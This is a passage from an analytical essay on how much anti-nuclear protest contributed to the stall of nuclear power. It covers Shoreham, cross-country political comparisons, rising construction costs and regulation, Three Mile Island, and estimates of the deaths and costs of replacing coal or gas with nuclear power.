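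The Greens became a national party in 1980 and entered the federal parliament in 1983. They did not join the federal government, where they could pass the phase-out law, until 1998, 23 years after the occupation at Wyhl. For most of that time their influence came through the Social Democrats, who needed to win back voters they had lost to the Greens.

### Shoreham: $5.6 billion for a plant that never opened

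At Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, opponents closed a plant after the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) had finished building it. Local leaders had welcomed the plant when LILCO announced it in the mid-1960s. The head of the county government called it a "stupendous installation", according to News 12's *Power of the People*.

The New York State Comptroller's *Staff Study* (1996) records how the estimates grew from the first, made in 1965, of $65 million to $75 million. The cost per kilowatt in the table is the total cost divided by the plant's capacity. It includes interest, unlike an overnight construction cost, and is not adjusted for inflation.

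| Date of estimate | Capacity (megawatts) | Cost | Cost per kilowatt | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 540 | $124 million | $230 | 1973 |
| 1969 | 820 | $217 million | $265 | 1975 |
| 1973 | 820 | $560 million | $683 | 1977 |
| Final cost | 820 | $5.6 billion | $6,829 | Completed 1985, never in commercial use |

The cost per kilowatt rose about thirtyfold after 1967, while American consumer prices roughly tripled. LILCO attributed most of the increase to federal safety rules that became stricter during construction. Interest came to $2 billion, more than a third of the total cost. State regulators blamed the company's own mistakes for $1.4 billion.

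Local residents had contested the Shoreham plant's construction permit at hearings in the early 1970s, but the protest that closed the plant came near the end of the project. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required a tested emergency plan for the surrounding area before it would license a plant to operate. Such plans normally depend on local police and officials. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that no plan could protect its residents in a serious accident, and stopped working on one with LILCO, the plant's owner. *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (Roberts, 1986), a memo by a White House lawyer who is now Chief Justice, explains that the county refused to take part in the test the commission required.

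LILCO had completed the main construction work in 1983, so the county's refusal can't account for most of the $5.6 billion. But the refusal kept the plant idle while the company went on borrowing. Public anger grew as customers began to see how Shoreham would affect their bills. In September 1985 Hurricane Gloria caused widespread power cuts, and many people thought LILCO was slow to respond. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 added to the anger. That July the state legislature created the publicly owned Long Island Power Authority, with the power to take over the company and close the plant.

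Federal regulators eventually bypassed the county. They tested LILCO's own evacuation plan without local participation in 1986 and approved it, and in April 1989 the commission granted Shoreham a full operating licence. But six weeks earlier, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*, the company had already agreed to hand the plant to the state for one dollar. LILCO was close to bankruptcy, and in return the state let it raise its prices.

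The same tactic failed at Seabrook. Massachusetts, whose border is a few miles from the plant, also refused to take part in evacuation planning, but in 1987 the commission changed its rules so that it could accept a plan written by the utility. Seabrook opened three years later. New Hampshire's government wanted the plant to run, whereas New York's had decided that Shoreham should close.

LILCO's customers paid most of the plant's cost. Regulators made shareholders absorb the $1.4 billion that they had blamed on management. Shareholders recovered some of this through tax deductions, but they also went without dividends for five years. Customers had to pay the other $4.2 billion over 40 years, plus $965 million for closing the plant, dismantling it and holding the property. On these figures, customers bore almost four fifths of a total of about $6.6 billion.

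In 1994 Shoreham cost the average household $424, or 32 percent of its electricity bill. That summer LILCO's customers paid 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the national average was 9.3 cents. Residents who had opposed the plant because it was dangerous got what they wanted, but those who had opposed it because of its cost did not, though the legislature had expected bills to rise even if the plant opened. The power authority bought LILCO in 1998 and, according to Newsday, expected to pay off the debt from that purchase, which included some of Shoreham's, in 2026.

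### Why large protests in France changed little

Kitschelt's 1986 study compared France with Sweden, the United States and West Germany to explain why French protest achieved so much less than protest in some other countries. The four movements had similar aims and were opposed by similar alliances of companies and officials, so Kitschelt looked for the explanation in each country's political system, which he called its political opportunity structure.

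Kitschelt classified the political systems in two ways. A system is open if outsiders can easily get a hearing through parties, parliament and official consultations, and closed if they can't. A government is strong if it can carry out the policies it chooses. Centralised states with few independent courts tend to be strong. Kitschelt expected opponents to lobby, sue and campaign for votes in open systems and to turn to confrontation in closed ones. He also expected them to be able to obstruct policies they couldn't change if the government was weak.

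One of his measures was how late reactors were. The delays in the table are for plants that should have opened between 1976 and 1980.

| Country | Access for outsiders | Government's ability to carry out policy | Average delay by 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | 26 months |
| United States | Open | Weak | 86 months |
| France | Closed | Strong | 16 months |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | 56 months |

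Both long delays occurred in countries with weak governments. Access seems to have mattered more for the form protest took. Sweden's parties took up the nuclear question themselves, and in a 1980 referendum voters chose to finish the reactors already planned and phase them all out later. Opponents won a change of policy without holding up construction for long.

French opponents had neither access nor a way to obstruct. France had no atomic energy law with safety standards that a judge could enforce, so in most lawsuits opponents could only challenge errors of procedure. They sued over more than 14 planned plants between 1975 and 1981 and lost or had their cases thrown out almost every time. French activists sued about as often per reactor as German activists did, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the difference.

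The French parties did not give the protesters an opening either. The Socialists, their most likely allies, were divided, and the parties argued mainly about who should own the nuclear industry and profit from it. In July 1977, between 40,000 and 60,000 people marched on the site of an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville. The march ended in a battle with police in which one protester died. The Brokdorf protests had split Germany's governing parties, but the French movement lost much of its support after Malville and never fully recovered. It did win at Plogoff in Brittany, where the new Socialist government cancelled a plant in 1981, but the national programme continued.

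Four countries are too few to prove Kitschelt's theory. Each combination of access and strength has only one example, so any other difference between the countries might explain the delays. American utilities, for instance, also postponed plants because demand for electricity had slowed. Kitschelt considered one rival explanation, that countries without strong energy companies protect their nuclear programmes more firmly. That explanation fits France and the United States, but Sweden and West Germany also had fairly weak energy industries, and both retreated.

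Kolb tested the idea on 18 countries, using the share of planned reactors that each had cancelled or closed before Chernobyl. Across all 18, neither the openness of the political system nor the strength of the movement made a significant difference. Division among political leaders had the closest link to cancellations. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a later comparative study, similarly argues that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to change policy.

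Political openness mattered in Kolb's data once he left out four countries that had no nuclear programme when their movements began. But he and Kitschelt define openness differently. Kolb counts federalism and powerful courts as openness, so West Germany is among his most open systems. Kitschelt classed it as closed and treated the same features as weaknesses in the state's ability to carry out policy. Both agree that these features helped German opponents of nuclear power. Kolb's measure of success has a serious flaw, since it credits the movement with a cancelled reactor even if the utility dropped it for lack of customers.

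Kolb left out four countries, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, none of which built a nuclear power plant. Their movements were only moderately strong, but their governments had spent little on nuclear power and could give it up cheaply. In Denmark, Prime Minister Anker Jørgensen learned from opinion polls in August 1976 how unpopular reactors were. He announced that the country would adopt nuclear power only with broad public support, and the programme went no further.

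## How much of the stall was the movement's doing?

In the United States, slower growth in electricity demand and a shortage of money probably did more than protest to end reactor orders in the mid-1970s. The anti-nuclear movement had more influence on what a plant cost. Its lawsuits and licensing challenges helped bring about stricter rules, which made plants slower and more expensive to build. But regulators also tightened the rules after accidents and when engineers found new ways for reactors to fail, and none of the main cost studies separates the effect of protest from the effects of these other causes.

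### Cancellations before Three Mile Island

By the end of 1977, more than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities had cancelled 47 reactors. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) gives the yearly figures in the table and reports eight more cancellations in 1977.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 15 | 1 |
| 1971 | 21 | 1 |
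| 1972 | 38 | 5 |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 |
| 1975 | 4 | 6 |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 |

Utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 of the 200 or more reactors they had ordered, according to GAO. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40 percent of American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. By the end of September 1974, utilities had also deferred 70 reactors that they still meant to build, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

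Most of the reactors cancelled before the Three Mile Island accident had not begun construction. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) counts only three that utilities had abandoned during construction by then, compared with 32 between 1980 and 1984. The market for new reactors had therefore collapsed before the accident, but utilities abandoned few half-built plants until after it.

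Protest played some part in the early cancellations, usually alongside other causes. According to Power Magazine, Wisconsin regulators refused to certify Tyrone 2 in 1974 because electricity demand was growing too slowly and the public objected. Georgia Power blamed citizen opposition and changing regulations when it cancelled two reactors at Vogtle that year, but critics blamed the project's managers. Surry 3 and 4 in Virginia were cancelled in 1977 because demand had dropped sharply.

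Outright refusals like the one in Wisconsin were rare. By the end of 1982 utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, and states had forced only six of those cancellations by denying a certificate. Some of the denials rested on cost or low demand rather than on opposition to nuclear power.

### Demand, interest rates and cheaper fuels

From about 1960 until the early 1970s, Americans used about 7 percent more electricity every year. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to about 3 percent a year, according to Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. For a utility planning a reactor ten years ahead, this slowdown cut the expected growth in demand by the time the plant opened from 97 percent to 34 percent.

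Utilities soon had more plants than they needed. They normally aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than their customers use at the annual peak. This reserve jumped to 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, and stayed between 30 and 41 percent through 1984.

The slowdown fits the timing of the collapse in orders better than any other explanation. Government auditors put it first among five reasons for cancelled and delayed power plants in GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980). The others were difficulty raising money, slow and uncoordinated regulation, doubts about the acceptability of nuclear power, and construction problems.

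Utility managers gave similar answers in *Study of factors governing US utility nuclear power decisions*, which surveyed companies with about half the country's generating capacity. Their main reasons were finance, slower demand, delays in licensing and construction, and hostile state governments. Protest could have contributed to the delays and the hostility. Managers also had a motive to cite these factors rather than their own mistakes.

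Slower growth in demand can't fully explain the stall, because Americans kept using more electricity and utilities met much of the increase with coal. The oil crisis also hit France, where the government responded by ordering more reactors.

Interest rates rose too late to cause the collapse in orders. The prime rate, which banks charge their safest business customers, peaked at about 20 percent in 1980 and 1981. By then utilities had stopped ordering reactors, but many still had half-built plants to finance, and regulators were adding requirements after Three Mile Island. Because the high interest rates and new rules came at the same time, it is hard to say which of them led utilities to abandon 32 reactors between 1980 and 1984.

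Reactors looked cheap in the 1960s partly because manufacturers sold the early ones for less than they cost to build. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $132 per kilowatt, when a coal plant cost between $110 and $160. Manufacturers sold 13 plants on fixed-price terms before General Electric stopped offering them in June 1966. After that, utilities paid for any cost overruns. Montgomery and Quirk report that by 1978 many neutral observers agreed with environmentalists that reactors cost too much compared with coal plants.

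Later changes help explain why orders never recovered. A 1978 federal law opened the electricity market to independent producers, whose investors had to bear the risk of cost overruns that utilities had passed on to customers. Non-utility output rose from 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to almost 400 billion in 1995. Natural gas then became much cheaper, which gave companies that wanted a new power plant an easier choice than a reactor. Gas grew from 24 percent of American electricity in 2010 to 40 percent in 2022, according to AI Impacts.

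### Unfinished designs and poor management

Builders caused some of their own problems. According to Koomey, the industry moved to larger reactors before it had learned from the smaller ones, and began many plants with as little as 10 percent of the design complete. Pielke (2026) points out in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that four manufacturers sold competing designs, so what a crew learned on one plant often helped little on the next.

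Costs also varied widely among plants under the same federal rules. St. Lucie 2 in Florida was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident, yet its owner finished it in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Other plants completed after the accident cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt. Federal rules alone can't account for that gap. Management, state regulators, local opposition and luck might all have contributed.

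In a 1980 study of construction at nuclear plants, the average worker lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials or tools, 8 hours to overcrowding or coordination with other crews, and 5.75 hours to redoing earlier work. These figures come from *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), by Brian Potter for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Rule changes probably caused some of the rework, and some of the waiting too, since they disrupted delivery schedules, but regularly running out of tools is also bad management.

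### How safety rules raised costs

The first commercial reactors had few safety rules because nobody had much experience running them. Before the fight over Bodega Bay, designers of American nuclear plants had not considered earthquakes. Later they learned that tornadoes threatened many more sites than they had assumed. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through control cables and disabled safety equipment.

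Regulators responded to discoveries like these by requiring more protection. Builders had to strengthen structures, restrain pipes that might whip about if they broke, and separate backup equipment so that one fire could not destroy it all. The number of regulatory guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst whom Potter quotes.

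The rules did the most damage when regulators applied them to plants already under construction, a practice known as backfitting. If a new rule required a thicker pipe, workers might have to tear out the old one, and engineers might have to redesign the supports and anything else in the way. Other crews would wait or move elsewhere on the site, and interest built up during the delay. Since nobody knew how much work a plant would finally need, contractors charged their costs plus a fee instead of a fixed price, which gave them less reason to economise.

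Paperwork slowed even small changes. At Diablo Canyon in California, workers who found one component blocking another had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer, and wait for an approved drawing before moving the component. This took days or weeks, and the project needed thousands of such changes.

The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, estimated that the regulatory changes of the 1970s doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed for each unit of capacity and tripled the design work. A 1980 study found that rules introduced between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s had raised the cost of a plant by 176 percent. If these estimates are even roughly right, regulation was one of the main causes of rising costs before Three Mile Island.

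Protesters contributed to this regulatory ratchet. Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the increase in costs before 1970 to shortages of equipment, skilled labour and licensing staff. They conclude that the largest cause after that was changes won by intervenors, outsiders who contest a plant's licence. The Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971, which forced the Atomic Energy Commission to weigh environmental harm, alone affected 88 reactors then in licensing or construction.

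Montgomery and Quirk's conclusion is the best evidence that protest raised costs across the whole industry. But they based it on the industry's history and did not attempt a statistical test, because they thought the data were too poor. The changes they attribute to intervenors also include reviews of whether utilities were abusing monopoly power, which had little to do with opposition to reactors. And some of the stricter safety standards did not depend on protest, since regulators would surely have written new fire rules after the Browns Ferry fire anyway.

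### Radiation limits

People who blame regulation for the stall often trace the problem to the two principles behind American radiation rules. One is the linear no-threshold model, which treats the risk of cancer as proportional to the dose, however small. If 1,000 millisieverts raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by 5 percentage points, then one millisievert raises it by 0.005 points. That is a tiny risk for one person, but it would mean 50 extra deaths if a million people each received that dose.

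Regulators combine this model with the "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) principle, which requires operators to go below the legal limit where technology and cost allow.

Jack Devanney, an engineer who has worked on a new type of reactor, argues in his 2020 book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* that these principles let costs rise without limit. If no dose is safe, there is always more to reduce, and what counts as reasonable depends on what the industry can afford. When builders find a way to save money, regulators can ask them to spend it on lowering doses, so nuclear power never becomes much cheaper than its rivals. Regulators have little reason to hold back, since the public blames them for accidents but gives them no credit for cheap electricity. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, brought Devanney's argument to a wider audience in a review of the book.

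Devanney estimates that nuclear electricity costs $70 to $120 per megawatt-hour in the United States and could cost $30 to $40 under better rules. He also rejects the linear no-threshold model, because the body can repair damage from small doses spread over time.

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, defend both principles. They accept that cancer risk at low doses is hard to estimate, but they accuse critics of citing studies that find less risk than the model predicts and leaving out those that find more. The main international bodies on radiation have reviewed the evidence for decades and still recommend the model. Its rivals include a threshold below which radiation does no harm, and hormesis, the idea that small doses do some good. Guerra and Khlaaf say neither has strong evidence from people exposed to low doses. They also describe ALARA as a balance between safety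 and cost rather than a demand for safety at any price.

These arguments support the model as a guide to health risks, but they don't show that American regulators weighed cost against risk sensibly. One can believe that every dose carries some risk and still think that a plant should not spend millions of dollars to prevent a fraction of one expected death. The average dose near Three Mile Island was 0.017 millisieverts, which, on the assumption used above, would cause about one extra death per million people exposed.

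The history also weakens Devanney and Crawford's explanation. Scientific advisers endorsed the linear no-threshold model in 1956, well before utilities bought the cheap reactors of the 1960s, so the model alone can't explain why costs rose later. American regulators adopted an early form of ALARA around 1970, which fits the timing better. But most of the requirements on Komanoff's list protect against accidents such as fires, earthquakes and broken pipes rather than small routine releases. The model still matters for accidents, because regulators use it to estimate how many cancers a release would cause. No cost study discussed here isolates the cost of either the model or ALARA.

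### Where the "nine times" figure comes from

Critics of regulation sometimes say that American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts repeats this figure and blames stricter safety rules for the increase. It gives no separate source for the number but refers readers to Crawford and Potter for details.

The figure probably comes from Potter, who writes that plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt or less and that plants begun ten years later cost nine times that. He used construction costs that Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published in 2016. These are in 2010 dollars, so the ninefold increase accounts for inflation, but they are overnight costs, which leave out interest. The full increase was larger, because the later plants took 2.4 times as long to build and interest rates had risen.

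The comparison still exaggerates how much building costs changed, because manufacturers sold some of the plants begun in the 1960s at a loss. Montgomery and Quirk warn that the costs utilities reported for plants opening between 1968 and 1971 are far too low. The later plants were all unfinished when the Three Mile Island accident happened, so the ninefold increase includes the effects of everything that went wrong for the industry after 1979.

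Much of the ninefold increase in costs came late. Reported costs rose from about $150 per kilowatt for plants that opened around 1970 to $560 for those that opened in 1976. After adjusting for general inflation, costs slightly more than doubled, and the low early figures exaggerate even that rise. The ninefold figure also doesn't show what caused the increase. The 1980 study attributed a 176 percent increase to regulation, which implies that rules multiplied costs by about 2.8 up to the mid-1970s.

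### What engineers found in the cost records

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) studied which parts of a plant had become more expensive, and why. It began with the overnight costs (construction costs excluding interest) of 107 American plants. These costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four most common reactor designs, and for three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

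This is evidence against the idea that American utilities needed only to repeat a standard design. But plants with the same reactor often differed in other ways, so the United States never really tested full standardisation.

The researchers then split the cost of one common type of plant into 61 items, using government records for 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 percent of the increase in cost. The officials who kept the records blamed a growing number of safety rules, constant redesign, rework, inspections and low morale.

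Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the rising cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to interference from safety inspections and similar checks on site. They attributed about another 30 percent to research and development, including new designs, and most of the rest to falling productivity that safety rules did not directly require.

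The first of these figures covers the direct cost of one building, which made up only 3 to 4 percent of the plant's total, from 1976 to 2017. Potter misreads it as the minimum share of the whole plant's cost increase that regulation caused between 1976 and 1988. About 80 percent of the increase in the building's cost came after 1987, mainly because a newer design needed a much thicker steel shell. The figure also leaves out the cost of redesigns prompted by safety rules, so it is not an upper limit on the effect of regulation either. The records begin in 1976, so they do not cover the years when orders collapsed.

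### Costs in other countries

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected data to see whether nuclear power became more expensive everywhere. They covered 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. The institute, where two of them worked, favours nuclear power. They found that the United States was an outlier, as costs rose more slowly in most other countries and fell in South Korea. They concluded that nothing inherent in nuclear technology makes it more expensive over time.

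Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, used the same data to measure how costs changed as the world gained experience. The usual formula is C = axᵇ, where C is the cost per kilowatt, x is the total capacity built so far, and a and b are numbers fitted to the data. Each doubling of capacity multiplies the cost by 2ᵇ, so if b is −0.38, for instance, the cost falls by 23 percent.

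| Country | Cost change per doubling, early plants | Cost change per doubling, later plants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −23% | +94% |
| West Germany | −28% | +82% |
| Japan | −35% | +56% |
| India | −7% | +54% |
| France | −34% | +28% |
| Canada | −27% | +23% |
| South Korea | No early plants | −33% |

In the United States, costs stopped falling and began to rise with plants started in the late 1960s. The same happened later in Canada and Europe, and later still in Japan and India. Lang doesn't try to explain why. Lang sorts plants by when construction began, and a plant started in 1968 could still be subject to the new rules of the early 1970s. The early date therefore doesn't show that costs began to rise before the movement had much power.

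Costs rose fastest in the United States and West Germany, the two countries where Kitschelt found the longest delays and the best opportunities for obstruction. They rose much more slowly in France, where protesters rarely managed to delay a plant. This pattern is weak evidence that protest raised costs, because it covers only seven countries and France also had a single state utility that built reactors in standard series.

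Reactor costs can rise even when protest fails, as they did in France. A 2010 study by Arnulf Grubler found that costs rose substantially in real terms despite the French programme's central planning, standardised plants and stable rules. Grubler called this "negative learning by doing". As Pielke summarises the argument, reactors became larger and more complex with each generation, and their builders added more backup systems. Lovering and her co-authors reply that Japan and South Korea avoided this by making small changes to designs they already knew.

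Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, reject most of that case. They object that overnight costs leave out interest, which matters a lot for plants that take a decade to build. They also think the tiny demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s reveal little about modern ones, which would make the early cost declines in Lang's table much less meaningful. The original study's French data omit €10 billion of construction-related costs, and counting interest as well would raise the total from €73 billion to €106 billion.

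The reply also questions the South Korean figures, which came from the national utility and had no independent audit. Outside South Korea, costs rose almost everywhere after 1970. Koomey and colleagues complained that they could not check the data. The Breakthrough Institute has since put the data online, but this doesn't amount to an audit of the utility's accounts.

Costs appear to have fallen in China too. Pielke reports a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that found the cost per kilowatt dropped from about $5,180 for a plant begun in 1987 to about $1,300 for the newest reactors, mainly because Chinese-made parts replaced expensive imports. Independent checks are scarce here too. If the Chinese and South Korean figures are even roughly right, countries can avoid rising costs by building one design repeatedly under a single owner. Weak protest may have helped keep costs down, but South Korean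 costs kept falling for a decade after the country became a democracy in 1987.

### What Three Mile Island changed

The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 made it much harder to finish the plants then under construction, which were about a third of the American fleet according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. Pielke, citing Lovering and her co-authors, reports that the plants finished after the accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of plants finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the speed at which workers installed steel and concrete fell sharply between 1979 and 1980.

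Some of this difference probably has nothing to do with the accident. A badly managed plant takes longer to build, so it was more likely than a well-run one to be unfinished in 1979. The unfinished plants were also generally newer and had to meet more of the rules of the 1970s. Potter cites an estimate that the changes required after the accident added only about 10 percent to the labour cost of a new plant and 15 percent to its materials. If so, most of the extra expense at existing plants came from altering work already done, from delay, or from causes unrelated to the accident.

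Poberejsky and Gex think that the accident had a much larger effect. They used synthetic control, which combines other countries into an imaginary United States that matches the real one before the accident. The real country then built about 200 fewer reactors than the imaginary one. But American plants were still opening in the late 1970s because utilities had ordered them years earlier, so a comparison based on construction can easily miss the collapse in orders. The estimated effect of the accident would then include a decline that was already on its way, as well as the effect of anything else that hit the United States harder than other countries after 1979.

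Koomey and Hultman accept that the Three Mile Island accident raised costs, but they think slower demand, high interest rates and the industry's other problems together did more to prevent new orders. The timing supports their view, since utilities ordered only seven reactors in 1975 and 1976 and already had more generating capacity than they needed when the accident happened. The accident may still have made a later recovery less likely. By 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that no utility would seriously consider a new reactor.

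Equipment failures and operator mistakes caused the accident, so the movement can't take credit for the accident's effects on the industry. But opponents used the rules that followed, such as the emergency planning requirement that helped stop Shoreham. Without organised opposition, the accident would probably still have led to new rules, but there would have been fewer fights over them.

### How much to assign to protest

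Protest directly stopped only a small share of American reactors. States forced six of the 100 cancellations through 1982, and not all six were because of opposition. A few more companies mentioned public opposition when they canceled a plant, and protesters had stopped some other plants, such as Bodega Bay, before construction began.

The movement's indirect share is larger but much less certain. Utilities cited regulation as a cause of 37 of the cancellations, never as the only one, and cited lower demand forecasts for about half. Even if protesters had been responsible for every rule, these counts would link them to fewer than half of the cancellations. The counts may understate regulation's effect, though, because expensive rules also made plants harder to finance and made coal look cheaper.

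Protest was probably a secondary cause of the collapse in American orders and a more important cause of the rise in costs after 1970. Without the movement, utilities would have finished more of the plants they had begun, and more cheaply. Orders would still have fallen sharply in the second half of the 1970s, because electricity demand grew less than utilities had planned for.

Opposition explains more of the stall where voters or governments made the decision. Austria refused to open a finished plant, and Italy and Germany closed plants that could have kept running. Rising construction costs can't explain those decisions, because the plants were already built. But Chernobyl and Fukushima also changed opinion in ways that protest alone had not, and politicians often had their own reasons for acting.

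The evidence can't separate the effect of protest from the effects of other causes because the causes affected one another. A lawsuit did more harm when interest rates were high. A utility that no longer needed a plant had less reason to fight a delay, and could blame regulators for a decision it had made to save money. Koomey suggests comparing construction times with growth in electricity demand state by state. Adding a measure of local protest would show whether plants that faced stronger opposition took longer to build when demand was growing at the same rate.

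## What did the stall of nuclear power cost?

The stall probably caused many deaths where the unbuilt reactors would have replaced coal plants, because coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. Whether the stall cost money is less certain. Americans would have saved billions of dollars a year if nuclear power had become as cheap as its supporters think possible, but they would have paid billions more if the reactors had been as expensive as the newest American ones.

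To estimate the effects of the stall, researchers have to assume how many more reactors companies would have built without it, which fuel those reactors would have replaced and when, and what their electricity would have cost. Because these assumptions differ, estimates of the carbon dioxide emissions the extra reactors would have avoided range from 29 billion to 174 billion tonnes.

### A worked estimate for the United States

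AI Impacts estimates what the United States loses each year because new reactors are too expensive to build. It imagines that reactors replace coal plants for 20 percent of the country's electricity. That is about 800 of the roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) Americans use each year, and about as much as all the country's reactors produce now. One TWh is a million megawatt-hours (MWh).

AI Impacts assumes that nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per MWh than electricity from coal. For 800 million MWh a year, that would save $16 billion, or about 4 percent of the $400 billion that Americans spend on electricity each year.

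AI Impacts estimates deaths using rates from the website Our World in Data, which are 25 deaths per TWh for coal and 0.03 for nuclear power. Most of the nuclear deaths come from the evacuation around Fukushima. At these rates, generating 800 TWh a year causes 20,000 deaths a year with coal and about 24 with nuclear power.

Coal also releases greenhouse gases equal to about 800,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terawatt-hour, compared with about 3,000 tonnes for nuclear power. The switch would therefore avoid about 638 million tonnes a year. At the US government's figure at the time of $51 of damage per tonne, avoiding those emissions would be worth $32.5 billion a year, which AI Impacts rounds to $30 billion.

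The $20 saving is the least certain number in the calculation. AI Impacts partly relies on Devanney's estimate that nuclear power would cost $30 per MWh under better rules, compared with $50 for coal. It also derives a figure from estimates by the investment bank Lazard, which in 2020 put new American nuclear power at $129 to $198 per MWh. AI Impacts starts from $150 and assumes construction accounts for 80 percent of that, or $120. If Americans could build for a quarter of the price, as South Korea reportedly does, construction would fall to $30 per MWh and the total to $60.

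Lazard put the cost of coal power at roughly $70 to $160 per MWh, so nuclear power at $60 could save $10 to $100 per MWh. But the $60 figure depends on South Korea's unaudited costs being accurate, and on different regulation being enough to match them.

The death rate for coal is also uncertain. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) uses a similar rate of 28.7 deaths per TWh, based on a study of Europe. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 114 deaths per TWh, or 5,700 to 91,000 deaths a year for 800 TWh.

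One American study suggests the true number may be in the lower part of this range. In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, estimated that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of additional deaths a year, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. Those reactors produced nearly as much electricity as AI Impacts imagines switching.

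### Gas in place of coal, and Vogtle's costs in place of South Korea's

Replacing gas would save far fewer lives than replacing coal. AI Impacts estimates that gas causes 3 deaths per TWh and emits 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigawatt-hour. Switching 800 TWh from gas to nuclear power would prevent about 2,400 deaths and $20 billion of climate damage a year. It would save little or no money on electricity, because gas power already costs about what AI Impacts hopes nuclear power could cost.

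The two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia show what nuclear power has recently cost. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports that the first estimate of $14 billion later rose to $23 billion. The final cost was more than $30 billion. Repaying $30 billion over 40 years at 8 percent interest takes about $2.5 billion a year. The reactors can produce nearly 18 TWh a year, so construction adds about $142 to the cost of each MWh. Lazard estimates that running an existing reactor costs $29 per MWh, which brings the total to about $170.

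That is close to the middle of Lazard's 2025 range for new nuclear power, $141 to $220, which *Perspectives on nuclear power* (Weibezahn, Steigerwald and colleagues, 2026) compares with other sources. The table uses $60 per MWh for cheap nuclear power, $170 for nuclear power at Vogtle's cost, $80 for coal and $60 for gas. These prices come from slightly different years, so the results are approximate.

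| Switch of 800 TWh a year | Effect on the cost of electricity | Climate damage avoided | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal to cheap nuclear | $16 billion saved | $32 billion | 20,000 |
| Gas to cheap nuclear | About even | $20 billion | 2,400 |
| Coal to nuclear at Vogtle's cost | $72 billion extra | $32 billion | 20,000 |
| Gas to nuclear at Vogtle's cost | $88 billion extra | $20 billion | 2,400 |

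Replacing coal with nuclear power might have been worthwhile even at Vogtle's cost. Net of the climate benefit, Americans would pay about $40 billion a year to prevent 20,000 deaths, or $2 million per death. US government agencies usually value a prevented death at around $10 million or somewhat more. With the lowest death rate in Kharecha and Hansen's range, the cost would be about $7 million per death, still below that value. Replacing gas would cost about $28 million per death, more than the agencies' standard would justify.

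A company choosing a power plant would mostly look at the cost of electricity, because it can't charge people for cleaner air. Korzekwa (2023) similarly notes in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that much of the benefit of nuclear power would be spread across the public as better health. A reactor could therefore be good for the country and still lose money for its owner.

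Coal is the better comparison for the 1980s and 1990s, when American utilities relied on it to meet much of the growth in demand. By 2022 it supplied only 20 percent of American electricity, so switching 20 percent of the supply from coal to nuclear power would have closed every American coal plant. A reactor that opens in the 2030s is more likely to replace gas, or to compete with wind and solar. The stall therefore probably caused more deaths per unbuilt reactor in the past than it will in the future.

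### Germany closed reactors that were already paid for

Closing a working reactor is a clearer loss than failing to build one, because the money spent on construction can't be recovered. Germany closed about half its nuclear capacity in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

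They used hourly data on German power plants to train a machine-learning model. The model predicts how much each plant will produce from electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable output and the limits of the transmission network (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). The researchers then compared what happened between 2011 and 2019 with what the model predicted would have happened if the reactors had stayed open.

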